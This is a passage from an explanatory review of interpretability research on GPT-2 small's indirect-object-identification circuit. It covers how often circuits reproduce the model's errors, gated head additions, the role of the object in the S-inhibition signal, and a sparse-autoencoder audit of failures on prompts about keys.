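| the model expects another word, such as "the" | IO may still beat S | stays on IO |

A fault in a name mover's keys could also shift its attention, so the shift alone does not prove that the signal is at fault. The table still shows why the definition of an error matters. Zhang and colleagues count an error only when S scores above IO, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi count any first word other than IO as an error.

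### Whether circuits reproduce the wrong choices

Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit that explains the model should make the same mistakes. They therefore calculate two scores:

correct agreement = share of the model's correct answers on which the circuit makes the same choice

error agreement = share of the model's errors on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice

A single average would hide most of the problem. GPT-2 small preferred S on only 884 of their 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit could miss every error and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. These are the results for the four circuits whose faithfulness scores appeared in the previous section:

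| Circuit | Correct agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, mean ablation | Correct agreement, resampling | Error agreement, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, the 2022 circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. So the circuit mostly leaves out whatever leads the model to prefer S on those prompts.

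The model's errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the errors with correct answers that the model preferred by an equally small margin. The 2022 circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. A slight constant bias towards IO in the circuit would produce the same pattern, so they later tested for one by adding a constant in favour of S. This raised agreement on the errors only to 20.4% before agreement on the correct answers fell by about 0.4 percentage points, so a constant bias explains little of the gap.

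### Restoring heads with gates

To find the missing parts, Zhang and colleagues gave every head at every eligible position a gate, g:

output used = mean output + g × (actual output − mean output)

A gate of 0 ablates the head at that position and a gate of 1 restores it. Starting from the 2022 circuit, they used gradients to shortlist gates that should help when opened, then tested the candidates with every gate fully open or closed. They chose additions that raised error agreement, penalizing each added output and applying a larger penalty if correct agreement fell by more than half a percentage point. They used separate prompts for the search and for testing.

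The search chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit compared with the original as follows:

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | 32 of 225 (14.2%) | 99.34% |
| with 63 additions | 169 of 225 (75.1%) | 98.93% |

Random additions of a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so the choice of heads mattered. With resampling, agreement on the model's errors rose from 40.9% to 60.9%. The extension makes the account less simple, since it adds about 62 head outputs to the original 26 on a typical prompt. It reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so total agreement with the model hardly changes. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the researchers had meant to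 allow.

### How the object changes the signal

Zhang and colleagues used the 137 newly reproduced errors to test the pathway directly. They measured how the additions changed the part of the S-inhibition heads' output that comes from attending to S2. They then inserted only this change into the queries of the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers in the original circuit, leaving keys and values unchanged. The original circuit now chose S on 120 of the 137 prompts.

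Most of these errors can therefore pass through the same kind of query connection as the right answers do. The S-inhibition heads send a signal that favours the wrong name, and the later heads act on it. The 2022 account correctly identifies a route the error takes to the name movers but leaves out the inputs that distort the signal. The test also included the negative and backup heads, so it does not show how many errors the 12 edges to the three name movers would produce alone.

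Part of the distortion comes from the object. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from a different one, such as "snack" instead of "bone". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the change but held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object affects the choice of name largely through the S-inhibition heads, though other routes account for the remaining 39 corrections. The researchers did not identify which property of the object matters.

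The additions also affect the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had set aside without testing. Five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the name at IO, which changes the keys there. Inserting only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. At least 18 of the errors therefore appear under each of the two interventions. The changed keys mean that the same S-inhibition signal may steer the name movers less reliably for some names than for others. They are not evidence of a second route for that signal, because IO comes before the repetition.

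*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already found signs that the object matters. The study looked for prompts on which the IOI circuit's output differs most from the full model's. It paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for every pair. The average was 5.15 and the highest was 14.64. Keeping the object and place the same in both prompts lowered the average, but the worst cases were still far above it.

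They noticed that the worst cases often involve romantic objects, and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Of the ten worst pairs, four mention a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four mention a basketball. All four kiss pairs use the same prompt. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name, while the replacement prompt contains only names usually given to men, so gender could explain these cases as well as romance does. The full model answered all ten prompts correctly, so these are failures of the circuit as an explanation, not errors by the model.

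### Failures on prompts about keys

The object has a much larger effect in the audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, in which GPT-2 small failed on nearly every prompt about "the keys". They applied a published sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to the residual stream entering layer 8 and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of each prompt. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 146 features that differed between the 61 failed and 239 successful prompts.

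The feature that differed most responds to text about cryptographic keys. It was active on 42 of the failed prompts and 3 of the successful ones, and the same number of prompts in each group mentioned keys. The last three tokens of a prompt ending "gave the keys to" include the word "keys", so the feature may reflect only which object the prompt contained.

Further tests gave no evidence that the feature causes the failures. When the researchers removed it on the prompts about keys, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. In four of five random draws of prompts, another feature showed the largest difference, although the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys in every draw. A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the raw activations as from the 100 best features. Without the prompts about keys, only five features differed significantly,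 and only 19 failures remained. Removing one feature at one layer can't rule out a cause that involves several features or an earlier layer.

None of this is evidence that the S-inhibition pathway causes the failures. The features come from a point after heads 7.3 and 7.9 but before 8.6, 8.10 and all the name movers, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not measure the attention or output of any head. Most of the 61 failures probably don't involve a preference for S. Zhang and colleagues found that preference on only about 0.9% of prompts, which would be roughly 3 out of 300, though the wording of the audit's prompts could make it more common.

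The model may fail on these prompts because it continues with "the", since people often give keys to the owner or the manager. In all ten of the worst pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso published, "the" was among the full model's three most likely next words, so it is already a likely alternative to the name on ordinary prompts. The objects in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's dataset do not include keys, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their own list as the original one. Comparing the scores of IO and S on the failed prompts would show whether the model still ranks the right name higher. If it does, the pathway probably worked, and the failure is that the model doesn't predict a name at all. If S scores higher, the next step would be to check whether the name movers attend to S and whether restoring the S-inhibition signal from a prompt about another object corrects them.
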